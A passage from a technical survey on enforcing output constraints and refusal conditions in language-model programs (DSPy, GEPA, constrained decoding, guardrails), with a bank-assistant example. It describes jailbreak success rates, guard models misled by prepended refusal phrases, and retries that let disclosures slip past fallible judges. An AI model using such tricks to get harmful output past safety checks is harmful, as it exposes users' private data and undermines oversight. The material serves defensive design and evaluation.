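The detailed instruction listed the constraints, while the minimal one was only to write a tweet that answers the question. Under the detailed instruction, compiling with checks raised the share of engaging tweets from 2.0% to 73.0%, which the paper's introduction highlights. Under the minimal instruction, the same procedure lowered the share from 46.6% to 2.6%.

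The scoring helps explain the second result. Compiling with checks gained 97 percentage points on hashtags and lost 44 on engagement, and since the two count equally, the overall score rose. A search that maximizes this score would not reject such a prompt for its lower engagement. The paper also reports that the dull tweets were short, and suggests that the message for that check was too vague or that the constraints conflicted. Any conflict must be only partial, because one of the four programs did well on both measures.

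The demonstrations probably matter more than the instruction. The detailed instruction asked for an engaging tweet, and without demonstrations 32.2% of the tweets were engaging. Plain compiling kept that instruction, but the share fell to 2.0%. If a prompt contains only a few demonstrations and all of them are dull, the model may copy their style. The paper reports a single figure for each arrangement, without repeated compilations, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the instruction and how much from which demonstrations happened to be chosen.

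### Checks as written feedback: one round of GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimizer of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, that uses written explanations as well as scores. The optimizer changes only the instructions, and a second language model, the reflection model, writes the new ones.

To use it, the developer returns a sentence of feedback with the score:

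```python
def metric(gold, pred, trace=None, pred_name=None, pred_trace=None):
    correct = gold.answer.lower() in pred.answer.lower()
    words = len(pred.answer.split())
    return dspy.Prediction(
        score=(correct + (words == 1)) / 2,
        feedback=f"Number of words: {words}. The limit is one.")
```

Suppose that the program starts with the instruction "Answer the question". One round could go like this:

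1. GEPA chooses a program from its pool, which at first contains only the original.
2. It chooses the module whose instruction it will change. In a program with several modules, it takes them in turn.
3. It draws three training examples and runs the program on them. The answers are "The capital is Brussels", "Paris" and "It is Tokyo", which score 0.5, 1 and 0.5.
4. It sends the reflection model the current instruction, the inputs and outputs, the scores and the feedback. The reflection model proposes "Give only the name of the city, with no other words".
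5. It runs the program with the new instruction on the same three examples. The total rises from 2 to 3, so the new program survives. Without an improvement, GEPA would discard it.
6. It scores the new program on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out, and GEPA then returns the program with the highest average score on the validation set. In each round, the new instruction replaces the whole of the old one, including any safety wording.

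The reflection model can use the feedback from a failed check to work out how to fix the prompt. If the metric returns only a number, DSPy substitutes a sentence that repeats the score, and the reflection model has to infer the rule from the outputs. GEPA also leaves format failures out of the feedback by default, so a reply that breaks the declared output type may lower the score without any explanation. The developer can include these failures by setting `add_format_failure_as_feedback=True`.

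A metric written for BootstrapFewShot to score more strictly when it receives a trace doesn't suit GEPA. GEPA passes a trace when it collects feedback, which would trigger the stricter scoring, but the score should be the same as in an ordinary evaluation. DSPy warns about a mismatch by default.

Three examples are also a small sample for a constraint that rarely applies. If one training example in 50 tests a rule, only about one round in 17 includes it. In the other rounds, GEPA can accept an instruction that breaks the rule if the score on the three examples improves, and only the validation set can then reveal the violation.

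GEPA's way of choosing programs from the pool partly addresses this. It finds the programs with the highest score on each validation example, drops any program that another one dominates, and then picks at random, favoring those that lead on more examples. So a program can stay in the pool and pass on its instruction if it is the only one that handles a rare case correctly. But the final choice depends on the average score. If two of 100 validation examples test the rule, a program that fails both can still win by doing better on three others.

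### Measurements with newer models

Few researchers have measured how well programs satisfy constraints after optimization with newer models, and none of the measurements described here repeats the comparison between compiling with and without checks. Agrawal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. One of their six tests is IFBench, a set of requests with instructions about format or content that code can verify. These are the scores on held-out requests:

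| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 36.90 | 47.79 |
| MIPROv2 | 36.22 | 49.15 |
| GEPA | 38.61 | 52.72 |
| GEPA with merging | 28.23 | 55.95 |

GEPA improved the IFBench score by about two points for one model and five for the other. On HotPotQA, it raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 38 to 69. The IFBench gains were probably smaller because each request has its own constraints, so the compiled instruction can contain only general advice about following them, whereas a good search strategy applies to most HotPotQA questions.

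Merging, which is on by default in DSPy, combines the best modules of different programs in the pool. It improved GPT-4.1 mini's score but lowered Qwen3 8B's to well below its starting point, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to how the search divided its budget and when it merged. A simpler search that always changed the best program so far also lowered the Qwen score, to 30.44.

Constraint compliance can stay poor while the main task improves. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) gave GEPA a score that equally weighted IFBench violations and the quality of answers to privacy-sensitive requests. Quality rose from 46.1 to 83.3, but the violation rate went from 62.0% to 68.0%. With 128 test examples, that increase could be chance, but there was no sign of the improvement the score was meant to encourage. *CAPO*'s own method sets a separate limit for each constraint and gives more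 weight to the constraints whose limits current prompts exceed. It met every limit in six customer-service settings, while GEPA did so in one.

The same work includes a rare measurement of refusals. The score rewarded correct answers to maths problems and penalized both failing to refuse harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, among other things. Before optimization, the program failed to refuse one of 128 harmful requests and wrongly refused 22 of 128 harmless ones. After optimization with GEPA, it still failed to refuse one harmful request and wrongly refused 20 harmless ones. The starting prompt left almost no room for improvement on harmful requests, so this is weak evidence about whether GEPA can teach a program when to refuse.

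### Passing in training and passing in use

If the metric is strict and the developer leaves out unfiltered examples, the search can guarantee that every stored demonstration passed the check. A new output may still fail, because the model generates it from a new input. The validation score estimates how often new outputs will pass, but this estimate is too optimistic because the search used the same score to choose the program.

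Suppose that 16 candidate prompts would each pass on 90% of all inputs, and that the validation set has 50 examples. If their results are independent, the best of the 16 will score about 97% on average, because it was lucky on those 50 examples and not because it is better than the others. The problem is worse with GEPA if the developer provides no validation set, because GEPA then uses the training set for validation as well as training. DSPy logs a warning that this overfits the prompts.

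In the multi-hop results in *DSPy Assertions*, the compiled programs passed more of their suggestions on validation questions than on test questions. The uncompiled program passed 66.3% on validation and 66.2% on test. Plain compiling gave 71.3% and 63.4%, and compiling with checks gave 78.3% and 71.6%. Chance may explain part of the gap, but from the validation figures alone, plain compiling would have appeared to make the program more compliant, even though its pass rate on test questions fell.

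Validation scores can rank programs in the wrong order. Milojković (2026), in *Optimization of Large Language Model Prompts Using the DSPy Framework*, used MIPROv2 to compile a classifier for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The classifier never violated its format constraint, before or after optimization. One version had a new instruction, one had demonstrations, and one had both. The version with both scored lowest of the three on the validation set, with a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy averaged over the two classes) of 0.834, but highest on the test set, with 0.936.

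It also had the highest validation risk, 86 compared with 64 for the new instruction alone, on a scale that weights a missed jailbreak five times as heavily as a false alarm. Milojković interprets this as a trade-off between F1 and risk, but the F1 advantage comes from the test set, while the risk figures come from the validation set, where this version was worse on both measures.

A separate test set removes the bias from selection, but it can't establish that a program always passes. Plain compiling produced valid JSON for all 500 test quizzes, but a program with a true failure rate of 0.6% would do the same about one time in 20. Such a program would produce invalid JSON for about 6,000 of every million quizzes, so a developer who needs every quiz to be valid still has to check each one at run time.

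The estimate also applies only to the prompt and the kind of input tested. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for an instruction that would lower GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths problems without removing information the model needed. The search added irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, and kept the rule about how to present the final answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the format rule's placeholder, the words "final answer" in angle brackets, instead of the number.

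## Constraints in types, decoders and query languages

Compiling can't guarantee that every new output will pass its checks, but controlling how the model generates text can guarantee this for some constraints. Constrained decoding does so by blocking every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format. DSPy's output types instead test the finished reply. The query language LMQL and a proposed database feature called semantic integrity constraints let the developer declare conditions in a query. Guardrail libraries put checks around the model call, and CAAF, a framework for engineering tasks, keeps its rules in a separate registry.

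| Approach | What it can express | When it applies | What it guarantees | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output type in DSPy | Permitted values, ranges, lengths, relations between output fields | After the reply | The parsed output fits the type | An error |
| Constrained decoding | Any set of strings that the tool's grammar or automaton can describe | At every token | A finished output belongs to the set | Usually nothing to see, though a length limit can cut an output short |
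| LMQL | Word counts, lists of options, stopping phrases | At every token | A finished value meets the conditions | Generation stops without a valid answer |
| Semantic integrity constraints | Conditions on form, meaning and sources | During or after a query step | Full compliance for coded checks, less for judges | Retries, then continue, drop the record or abort |
| Guardrail library | Formats, topics and the developer's own checks | Before or after the model call | No more than its checks detect | An action that the developer chooses |
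| CAAF | Formulas, and tests in outside tools such as simulators | After each step and on the combined result | An accepted output passes every registered test | Retries, or a report of the conflict for a person to resolve |

### Typed outputs

Pydantic can combine an enumeration, such as `Literal["daily", "weekly"]`, with limits on numbers and text:

```python
class Reminder(pydantic.BaseModel):
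    frequency: Literal["daily", "weekly"]
    hour: int = pydantic.Field(ge=8, le=20)
    text: str = pydantic.Field(max_length=100)
```

If an output field has this type, "monthly", an hour of 22 and a text of 130 characters all fail validation. DSPy's default adapter then requests a new reply in JSON from the model, and raises an error if that reply doesn't fit the type either. A type is therefore a hard constraint unless something catches the error, as BestOfN does.

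A Pydantic model can also run a validation function written by the developer, for example to reject a weekly reminder whose text doesn't name a day. But the function receives only the reply, so if the user asks for a reminder at ten and the language model writes nine, the reply still passes. For the same reason, a type can include a value for declining but can't check whether declining was the right response to the request.

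DSPy's JSON adapter can also send the type as a schema to model providers that support structured outputs. The provider can then enforce the listed values while the model generates the reply. The schema doesn't include the developer's own function, so that function still has to run afterwards.

### Masking tokens: a yes/no field

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Constrained decoding finds the tokens that can't lead to any permitted string and, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains, sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

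Suppose that a field asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, and permits only "yes" or "no". To keep the example small, only four tokens have any probability:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| no | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| It | 0.45 | 0 |
| Probably | 0.15 | 0 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.40, so dividing each token's probability by 0.40 gives the new values. Without the mask, the most likely reply begins with "It", perhaps as the start of "It depends on the dose". With the mask, the program always gets a valid answer, but the answer doesn't show that the model would usually have written neither word.

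Longer values cause a further problem, because the mask allows any token that can begin a permitted value, however unlikely the rest of that value is. Suppose the permitted values are "yes" and "not applicable". The model starts with "yes" with probability 0.1 and with "not" with probability 0.4. After "not", it nearly always writes "recommended", and it writes "applicable" with probability 0.01. Masking raises the probabilities of "yes" and "not" to 0.2 and 0.8, then forces "applicable" after "not". The program therefore gets "not applicable" four times in five, although the model without the mask would write "yes" 25 times as often as "not applicable".

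Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't lower the chance of the right answer, provided that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. Let P(y\*) be the model's probability of writing the right answer y\*, and let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to it. With masking, the probability becomes

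P(y\*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P(y\*). If "yes" is the right answer in the last example, masking doubles the probability of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2, but it also raises the probability of a wrong one, "not applicable", from 0.004 to 0.8. Before masking, a parser would have caught most wrong replies because they were also invalid.

The proof also assumes that the format permits the right answer. If a mask allows only one word, a model asked for the capital of Costa Rica can write "San" but cannot add "José", so the program may well receive "San". A check after the call would at least have rejected "San José" and left a sign that something was wrong.

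### LMQL: from readable conditions to masks

Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*, introduced LMQL, an early language for writing such constraints without dealing with tokens directly. A query looks like this:

```
argmax
    "The capital of Belgium is [ANSWER]"
from "gpt2-medium"
where len(words(ANSWER)) <= 1
```

The model fills the slot in square brackets. LMQL evaluates the condition on the partial answer and determines whether the result can still change. This avoids the wasted tokens of the simplest method, which is to generate a whole answer, test it and back up if it fails. The number of words can only grow, so an answer that already has two will fail whatever tokens follow. LMQL can therefore mask any token that would start a second word.

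This depends on rules about partial answers, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues wrote for built-in functions such as `words` and `len`. A condition can also call other deterministic Python functions, but those don't have such rules. If the conditions permit no token, generation stops without a valid answer. In the original tests, LMQL cut the cost of paid models by 26% to 85% while keeping or slightly improving accuracy.

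### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee of valid output is more useful when the constraint describes more of what makes an answer correct. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, tested constraints that vary widely in this respect. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, so masking each position separately doesn't work. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, so a point can go in either position, but putting one in both gives "..".

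Their method describes the permitted strings with a finite automaton, a set of states connected by labelled arrows. A string is permitted if its tokens lead from the start state to an accepting state. At each step, the algorithm draws a complete sequence from the model's predictions, restricted to the sequences that the automaton accepts. Every output therefore satisfies the constraint. These are the results for the model Dream-7B with greedy decoding, in percent:

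| Task | What the automaton requires | Constraint met without it | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Valid arithmetic steps that end at the target number | 53.6 | 53.6 | 100 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | The grid format, with the given cells unchanged | 38.0 | 36.4 | 92.4 |
| Function calls in JSON (BFCL-Live) | A call that fits the function's schema | 86.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
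| Database queries (Spider) | SQL grammar, with tables and columns that exist | 72.2 | 52.7 | 53.0 |

In Countdown, the constraint fully defines a correct answer, so every output it permits is correct. In the database task, more than a quarter of the queries broke the constraint before it was enforced, but making them all valid added almost no correct answers.

The Sudoku automaton doesn't enforce the rules for rows, columns and boxes, because that would take exponentially more states. A few lines of code could check the same rules on a finished grid, so a constraint can be easy to check and still be impractical to enforce during generation. The method also doesn't support context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth, though tools for left-to-right models, such as XGrammar, do.

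The guarantee can also fail when output length is limited. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) found in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* that syntax errors can remain when too few tokens are left to complete the required structure.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes constrained generation as controlling "form but not content". This fits most grammars, but *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) enforces some properties of what C code does. The system translates rules about the code into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy them. For example, it blocks `16 / num` unless the earlier code establishes that `num` isn't zero. If the solver can't decide, the system can reject the token or continue and check again later. A solver can check for division by zero because the error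 has an exact definition, but there is no comparable definition for whether a paragraph gives medical advice.

### Whether masking makes answers worse

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared asking small models for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema. On short reasoning tasks, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid either way, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

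Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters and attributed most such losses to differences in the prompt and format. In one task, the models had to join the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and reasoning, masking the final answer raised average accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across six models. *The Format Tax* (2026) also reports only a small gap between masked and unmasked generation under the same prompt.

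Ray's calendar result is hard to explain by masking alone. If the model's own entries were all valid, a mask for the same format should have removed very little. The prompts may have differed, or the enforced schema may have been stricter than the validity test, for instance about field order. Ray recommends letting the model solve the task first, then applying the schema only to the final answer, which would avoid the problem in either case.

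### Constraints in database queries

Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose a way to declare constraints on text that a language model writes during a database query. Their main example goes through health records, summarizes each patient's medical history and selects patients who are likely to have sepsis. A simplified part of such a query looks like this:

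```sql
FROM patients
|> EXTEND ABSTRACTIVE p'summarize {history}' AS summary
   RETRY 1 CONTINUE ON FAIL
|> ASSERT summary GROUNDED
   AND summary EXCLUDES p'test results'
   AND LENGTH(summary) < 1000
```

The letter `p` marks text that goes to a language model. The `ASSERT` clause states three conditions, and `RETRY 1` allows one more attempt if the summary breaks any of them. The developer also chooses what happens if the retry fails:

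- `CONTINUE` passes the faulty summary to the rest of the query.
- `IGNORE` drops the record, along with any results that depend on it, and continues with the others.
- `ABORT` stops the whole query.

`CONTINUE` makes the constraint soft, like Suggest, while `IGNORE` and `ABORT` make it hard. `IGNORE` is useful when one bad output shouldn't hold up thousands of good ones. But in this example, it could drop a patient with sepsis from the list because the summary was too long.

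Lee and colleagues divide the constraints into classes, which need different checks:

| Class | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A date has the form YYYY-MM-DD | Code |
| Inclusion and exclusion | A summary leaves out test results | Code for listed words or patterns, a judge for topics or tone |
| Grounding | Lab results come from the patient's record | Code for word-for-word extracts, a judge or fact-checking model for summaries |
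| Soundness | The reasoning behind a sepsis prediction is valid | A judge |
| Relevance | The extracted history is medical, not social | A judge |

A further class, called assertions, accepts any other condition that the developer can write.

The coded checks, which Lee and colleagues treat as completely reliable, are reliable only for the condition as written. A lab result quoted word for word passes the grounding check even if it comes from an earlier admission, and a list of banned words misses a paraphrase. Lee and colleagues propose estimating the judges' error rates from human labels or past queries. They also suggest looking for conflicts between constraints before the query runs, which could have helped with the tweet program's competing suggestions. The paper is a design proposal without experiments, so it provides no evidence about how often the judges would be wrong or the retries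 would succeed.

### Guardrail libraries

Guardrail libraries offer similar checks for programs other than database queries. *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a file format from Guardrails AI in which the developer lists the expected structure, the validators and the corrective actions. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which the survey describes as similar in design, limits the topics and templates of a conversation.

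NeMo Guardrails can also check a user's message before the main model receives it. A refusal condition fits well here because the program can decide whether to decline before the main model generates any output. But if a language model classifies the message, the check is only as accurate as that model's classification.

### Which constraints developers want

*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,087 prompt templates that developers had shared on LangChain's public Prompt Hub by May 2024 and pairs them with 12,623 criteria for the outputs, about six per prompt. GPT-4o, rather than the developers, wrote the criteria. It proposed a list for each prompt, added requirements it had missed, and then removed any that were incorrect, redundant, irrelevant or difficult to validate. When the researchers checked the lists for 200 prompts, they removed fewer than 0.2 criteria per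 list on average and added fewer than 0.02.

Structured output was the most common type of criterion, often combined with following instructions or staying on topic. Other criteria concerned length, style, required or forbidden content, and truthfulness. The dataset probably makes developers' needs look easier to check than they are, because GPT-4o had removed the criteria that were hard to validate.

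None of the categories is for refusals, but some criteria concern when to answer. One requires the program to reply "I don't know" if the context doesn't contain the answer. Vir and colleagues class it as preventing hallucination.

### A registry of rules outside the pipeline

An organization with many programs may want to keep its rules in one place. *Harness as an Asset* (Zhang, 2026) presents the Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF), which stores them in versioned files written in YAML, a readable text format. Before using a set of rules, the organization tests it on examples that should pass and examples that should fail. A similar test with a faithful tweet might have exposed the tweet program's broken judge. After testing, the organization freezes the files so that neither the agents nor ordinary users can change a rule during a run. Relaxing a rule requires formal approval.

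CAAF divides a task into steps, tests each result and then tests the combined result against all the rules. Python assertions or outside tools do the testing, and a language model turns each failure into a specific correction. CAAF marks passing values as read-only in the next prompt to keep one repair from undoing another. If the rules contradict each other, it stops and gives a person a list of options.

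In Zhang's first test, a car is traveling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts its sensor range to 30 meters. The model has to choose a speed for five seconds later. The stopping-distance rule allows at most 55 km/h, but the braking limit requires at least 84 km/h, so the model should report a conflict. GPT-4o on its own never did so in 30 trials, although it succeeded in 90% of trials when the prompt hinted at a paradox. CAAF, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini without a hint, reported the conflict in all 30 trials.

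The second test, on a chemical reactor, has seven rules, three of which can't all hold together. Here Zhang also gave models the coded checks as a tool, without the rest of CAAF. Access to correct checks was not enough for the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed all 20 trials because it kept fixing one violation and causing another until it ran out of attempts. Haiku succeeded in all 20 trials when it ran inside CAAF. Claude Opus 4, with extended thinking, found the conflict in all 20 trials using only the checks.

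Zhang designed both tasks, and a system that always reported a conflict would get a perfect score on them. To rule out that CAAF was doing this, Zhang ran it on a version of the driving task with a sensor range of 90 meters, where speeds from 84 to about 95 km/h are valid. CAAF chose a valid speed on its first attempt in all 20 trials, so these trials don't test its corrections.

The rules in both tasks are also numerical formulas, so the trials provide little evidence about rules that need a judge.

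## Writing a refusal condition as code

A refusal condition usually mixes exact tests with judgments about meaning. For example, a bank's chat assistant might be required to answer a customer's questions about their own accounts but not disclose another customer's details. If its lookup function can read every account at the bank, the lookup itself won't prevent such a disclosure.

### The safety half and the helpfulness half

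The two-way rule from the background section splits into two halves. With H(x) for "the program must decline request x" and R(y) for "output y is a refusal" (R(x) and D(y) in that section), they are:

- Safety: H(x) → R(y)
- Helpfulness: ¬H(x) → ¬R(y)

An implication holds automatically when its first part is false, so any one request can break only one of the halves:

| The customer asks for | The output is | Safety half | Helpfulness half |
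|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor's balance | A refusal | Holds | Holds |
| A neighbor's balance | The balance | Broken | Holds |
| Their own balance | A refusal | Holds | Broken |
| Their own balance | The balance | Holds | Holds |

If 50 of 1,000 requests concern another customer, a program that always refuses satisfies the safety half of the condition on all 1,000 but violates the helpfulness half on the 950 that don't.

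Some published tests check only whether a program resists harmful requests. *DSPy Guardrails* (Yu and He) tested a jailbreak method on an OpenAI model with 20 prompts. The attack succeeded on 75% of them when the model had eight worked examples in its prompt, on 30% with a DSPy program that took a safeguard text as an extra input, and on 5% (one prompt) after BootstrapFewShot had compiled that program. The test included no harmless requests, so a program that refused everything would have had the best score.

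The formula also treats every output as either a refusal or an answer, but some outputs are neither. A clarifying question such as "Which account do you mean?" discloses nothing, but if it counts as an answer, it violates the safety half of the formula whenever the customer was asking about a neighbor. The developer has to decide how each check should treat such replies.

### A gate before the model call

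The simplest design tests H before the model runs:

```python
def reply(customer, account, question):
    if account not in customer.accounts:        # H(x)
        return "I can only discuss your own accounts."
    return assistant(records=load(account), question=question).answer
```

If the customer picks the account from a menu, this gate needs no classifier. For any account outside the customer's list, the program returns a fixed sentence without loading the records or calling the model. This enforces the safety half exactly but not the helpfulness half, because the model can still refuse to discuss an account that passes the gate.

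Many customers will type a question instead, such as "How much does my sister have in savings?" Either a model extracts the account from the text, or a classifier decides whether the question concerns someone else. Extraction is safer because the list still determines which records the program loads. A wrong extraction can cause an unnecessary refusal or an answer about the wrong one of the customer's accounts, but it can't load anyone else's records. If a classifier is the only check and the lookup is unrestricted, any request the classifier misses can expose another customer's records.

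Even the exact version depends on what the bank counts as another customer's details. "Who sent me £40 on Monday?" is about the customer's own account, but the answer names somebody else, so a classifier that looks for mentions of other people might well reject the question.

Lemos and colleagues tested a classifier of this kind in DSPy, with jailbreaks in place of bank details. The program reads a prompt, reasons step by step and returns true or false. They compiled it for GPT-4o-mini with 50 training prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 50 others. The last row below is a count, and the rest are percentages:

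| | Handwritten prompt | DSPy, not compiled | DSPy, compiled | DSPy with majority vote, not compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.0 | 82.9 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| Precision | 72.4 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| Recall | 100 | 82.4 | 100 | 92.6 |
| F1 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 92.7 | 91.0 |
| Prompts not answered | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The compiled program's perfect recall is weak evidence that it catches every jailbreak. Its figures are consistent with catching 19 out of 19 jailbreaks, with three false alarms. A detector that misses one jailbreak in seven would also catch all 19 about one time in 20. The cloud provider's content filter had also blocked some of the test prompts, including actual jailbreaks, and Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that this raised recall. The number of blocked prompts varied, so the columns don't cover the same test set.

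The 59% accuracy reported for the handwritten prompt must be a mistake. Its recall was perfect, so every error was a false alarm. Its precision was 72.4%, so false alarms made up 27.6% of the flagged prompts and at most 27.6% of all prompts. Accuracy was therefore at least 72.4%, and the improvement to 93% was smaller than it appears. The comparison is also uneven, because the handwritten prompt told the model to answer harmless questions as well as classify them.

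The filter interrupted the optimization too, so Lemos and colleagues optimized only the demonstrations. Although the metric measured only recall, the compiled program didn't flag everything, and it probably raised fewer false alarms than the handwritten prompt. But the test is too small to show how often such a gate would let a forbidden request through.

### A phrase test on the output

The second design runs the model first and looks for a refusal in what it wrote:

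```python
OPENINGS = ("i can't", "i cannot", "i'm sorry")

def is_refusal(answer):                         # R(y)
    return answer.lower().startswith(OPENINGS)
```

This code checks only whether the output begins with one of three strings. Used as R(y), it is a crude classifier that makes errors in both directions. It misses the refusal "That account belongs to someone else." "I cannot see any fees on your account this month" is a useful answer, but the function counts it as a refusal. It also misses "I can’t" if the model writes a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one.

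The worst error is approving an output that opens with an apology and then gives the neighbor's balance, which happens because the function checks only the opening. The function also has no test for H, so the developer still needs a separate one. A phrase test is good enough for roughly counting refusals in a log, but it shouldn't decide what a customer sees.

### An output type with a value for declining

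A type can make R(y) exact:

```python
class Answered(pydantic.BaseModel):
    kind: Literal["answered"]
    text: str

class Declined(pydantic.BaseModel):
    kind: Literal["declined"]

class BankReply(dspy.Signature):
    """Answer from the records. Decline if the question
    is about another customer."""
    records: str = dspy.InputField()
    question: str = dspy.InputField()
    reply: Answered | Declined = dspy.OutputField()
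```

Every valid reply is now either an answer or a refusal, and one line of code can check which. The program shows the customer `reply.text` for an answer and a fixed sentence for a refusal. A refusal has no text field, so it can't contain an apology followed by a balance.

The model still selects between the two kinds, so it is in effect the classifier for H. It can also return `Answered` with a polite refusal in the text field, and that refusal would be typed as an answer.

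If a strict output format has no value for declining, it can lead the model to make something up. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* warns that the model always tries to fit the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema. For example, if the only output field is a number called `balance`, the model will probably supply a number even when the input doesn't give a balance.

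The same guide describes a second kind of refusal that the developer's type doesn't cover. When the model declines for its own safety reasons, its reply doesn't necessarily follow the schema, so OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field called `refusal`. Code that reads only the structured reply could mistake the refusal for a broken output and retry. A program that calls the API directly should therefore test for both the bank's refusals and the model's.

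### A judge

The fourth design asks a language model whether the answer discloses anything it shouldn't:

```python
class Disclosure(dspy.Signature):
    """Does the answer reveal details of an account
    that is not in the list?"""
    own_accounts: list[str] = dspy.InputField()
    answer: str = dspy.InputField()
    discloses: bool = dspy.OutputField()

judge = dspy.Predict(Disclosure)

def no_disclosure(args, pred):
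    verdict = judge(own_accounts=args["own_accounts"],
                    answer=pred.answer)
    return 0.0 if verdict.discloses else 1.0
```

The judge tests the reply for harm rather than for its form. It can catch a disclosure that follows an innocent question, which a check on the request alone would miss. If the program stops when the score is zero, no answer the judge rejects will reach the customer, but the program can't guarantee that the judge's verdicts are correct.

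The judge may also lack the information needed for that verdict. "The balance is £1,204", for example, doesn't show whose balance it is. Code can do better here because the program can record which accounts the lookup function opened and withhold the answer if any of them is outside the customer's list. The judge is then needed only for questions that can't be resolved from this record, such as whether a list of payments reveals too much about the person who made them. Neither check would detect details that leak gradually over several acceptable answers.

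The rate at which judges miss violations varies a lot. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests and responses as harmful or harmless. On one of the two main test sets, the guards missed 19% to 38% of the harmful responses.

Feng and colleagues then added a refusal phrase to the harmful responses without changing the rest of the text. Depending on the guard, this changed the verdict from harmful to harmless for another 5% to 38% of the responses. For the most affected guard, adding neutral sentences had the same effect on fewer than 1%. The training data may explain the difference. In one widely used set, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts was labeled "harmful", so a guard could learn to rely on the wording of a refusal instead of reading the rest. Two guards trained on a more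 varied set of safe responses reacted to refusal phrases only slightly more than to neutral sentences.

Five of the guards also report whether a response is a refusal, so they can serve as checks for R(y). They recognized at least 98% of real refusals, but they also labeled 10% to 19% of complying responses as refusals. In the bank program, mislabeling a complying response this way would make a disclosure look like a correct refusal, or a good answer look like over-refusal.

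Feng and colleagues cut the average effect of the added phrases from 16.4% to 3.4% across seven guards by switching off a small set of internal components, but this requires access to the guard's weights. An explicit `Declined` value helps without that access, because the program never shows free text with a refusal, and the judge only has to check replies marked as answers. The test sets contained generally harmful content, so a judge for bank details could do better or worse than these guards.

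### When a task check works against the refusal

A developer who wants balance questions answered with a figure might add this check:

```python
def has_amount(args, pred):
    return float(any(c.isdigit() for c in pred.answer))
```

If the customer asks for a neighbor's balance and the model correctly declines, the refusal fails the check because it contains no digit. With DSPy's original assertions, the model would have seen its refusal again with a message such as "State the amount". Refine generates its hint from the check's source code, so the hint would probably ask for the amount too. Either request would push the model to break the bank's rule.

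BestOfN gives the model no hint, but it can still do damage by discarding refusals and selecting an answer that discloses the balance. Suppose the model declines such a request 90% of the time and gives the balance the other 10%. With three independent attempts, the probability that the wrapper returns a disclosure rises to about 27% (1 − 0.9³), and with five it rises to about 41%, although the model itself hasn't changed.

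Less obvious checks can have the same effect. DSPy's example check for factual accuracy only instructs the judge to determine whether a statement is accurate, so it's unclear how the judge should treat "I can't share that". Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* describes a metric that counts a reply as fully incorrect if the program can't parse it. That rule is sensible for a program that rates search results, but in the bank program it would give a refusal in plain prose the lowest possible score.

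The fix is to apply the task check only when the program should answer. If T(x, y) means that the output passes the task check, the full rule is

(H(x) → R(y)) ∧ (¬H(x) → (¬R(y) ∧ T(x, y))).

With the explicit type, this becomes:

```python
def reward(args, pred):
    declined = pred.reply.kind == "declined"    # R(y)
    if must_decline(args):                      # H(x)
        return float(declined)
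    return float(not declined and
                 any(c.isdigit() for c in pred.reply.text))
```

The function is only as accurate as `must_decline`. If that test wrongly returns false, the function rejects the correct refusal and the retries prompt the model for the figure again, as before. If the program can compute H reliably before the call, it has little need to retry until the model declines, because the gate can return a refusal without calling the model.

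The conditional check is most useful during compiling, when the developer can label each training example with the correct value of H and needs no classifier. At run time, it suits cases where H becomes clear only after the lookup, such as when an account turns out to belong to someone else.

### What retries do to a fallible check

Suppose that the customer asks for a neighbor's balance, that every attempt discloses it, and that the judge has a false-pass rate of 5%. If the program stops at the first failure, the balance gets through with probability 5%. If it retries, each new attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. With N attempts and independent errors, the probability is

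1 − (1 − 0.05)^N,

which is 14% for three attempts, 23% for five and 92% for 50. This is the earlier retry formula with the false-pass rate in place of the success rate. Retries help a good output get past a strict check, and they help a bad output get past a fallible one in exactly the same way.

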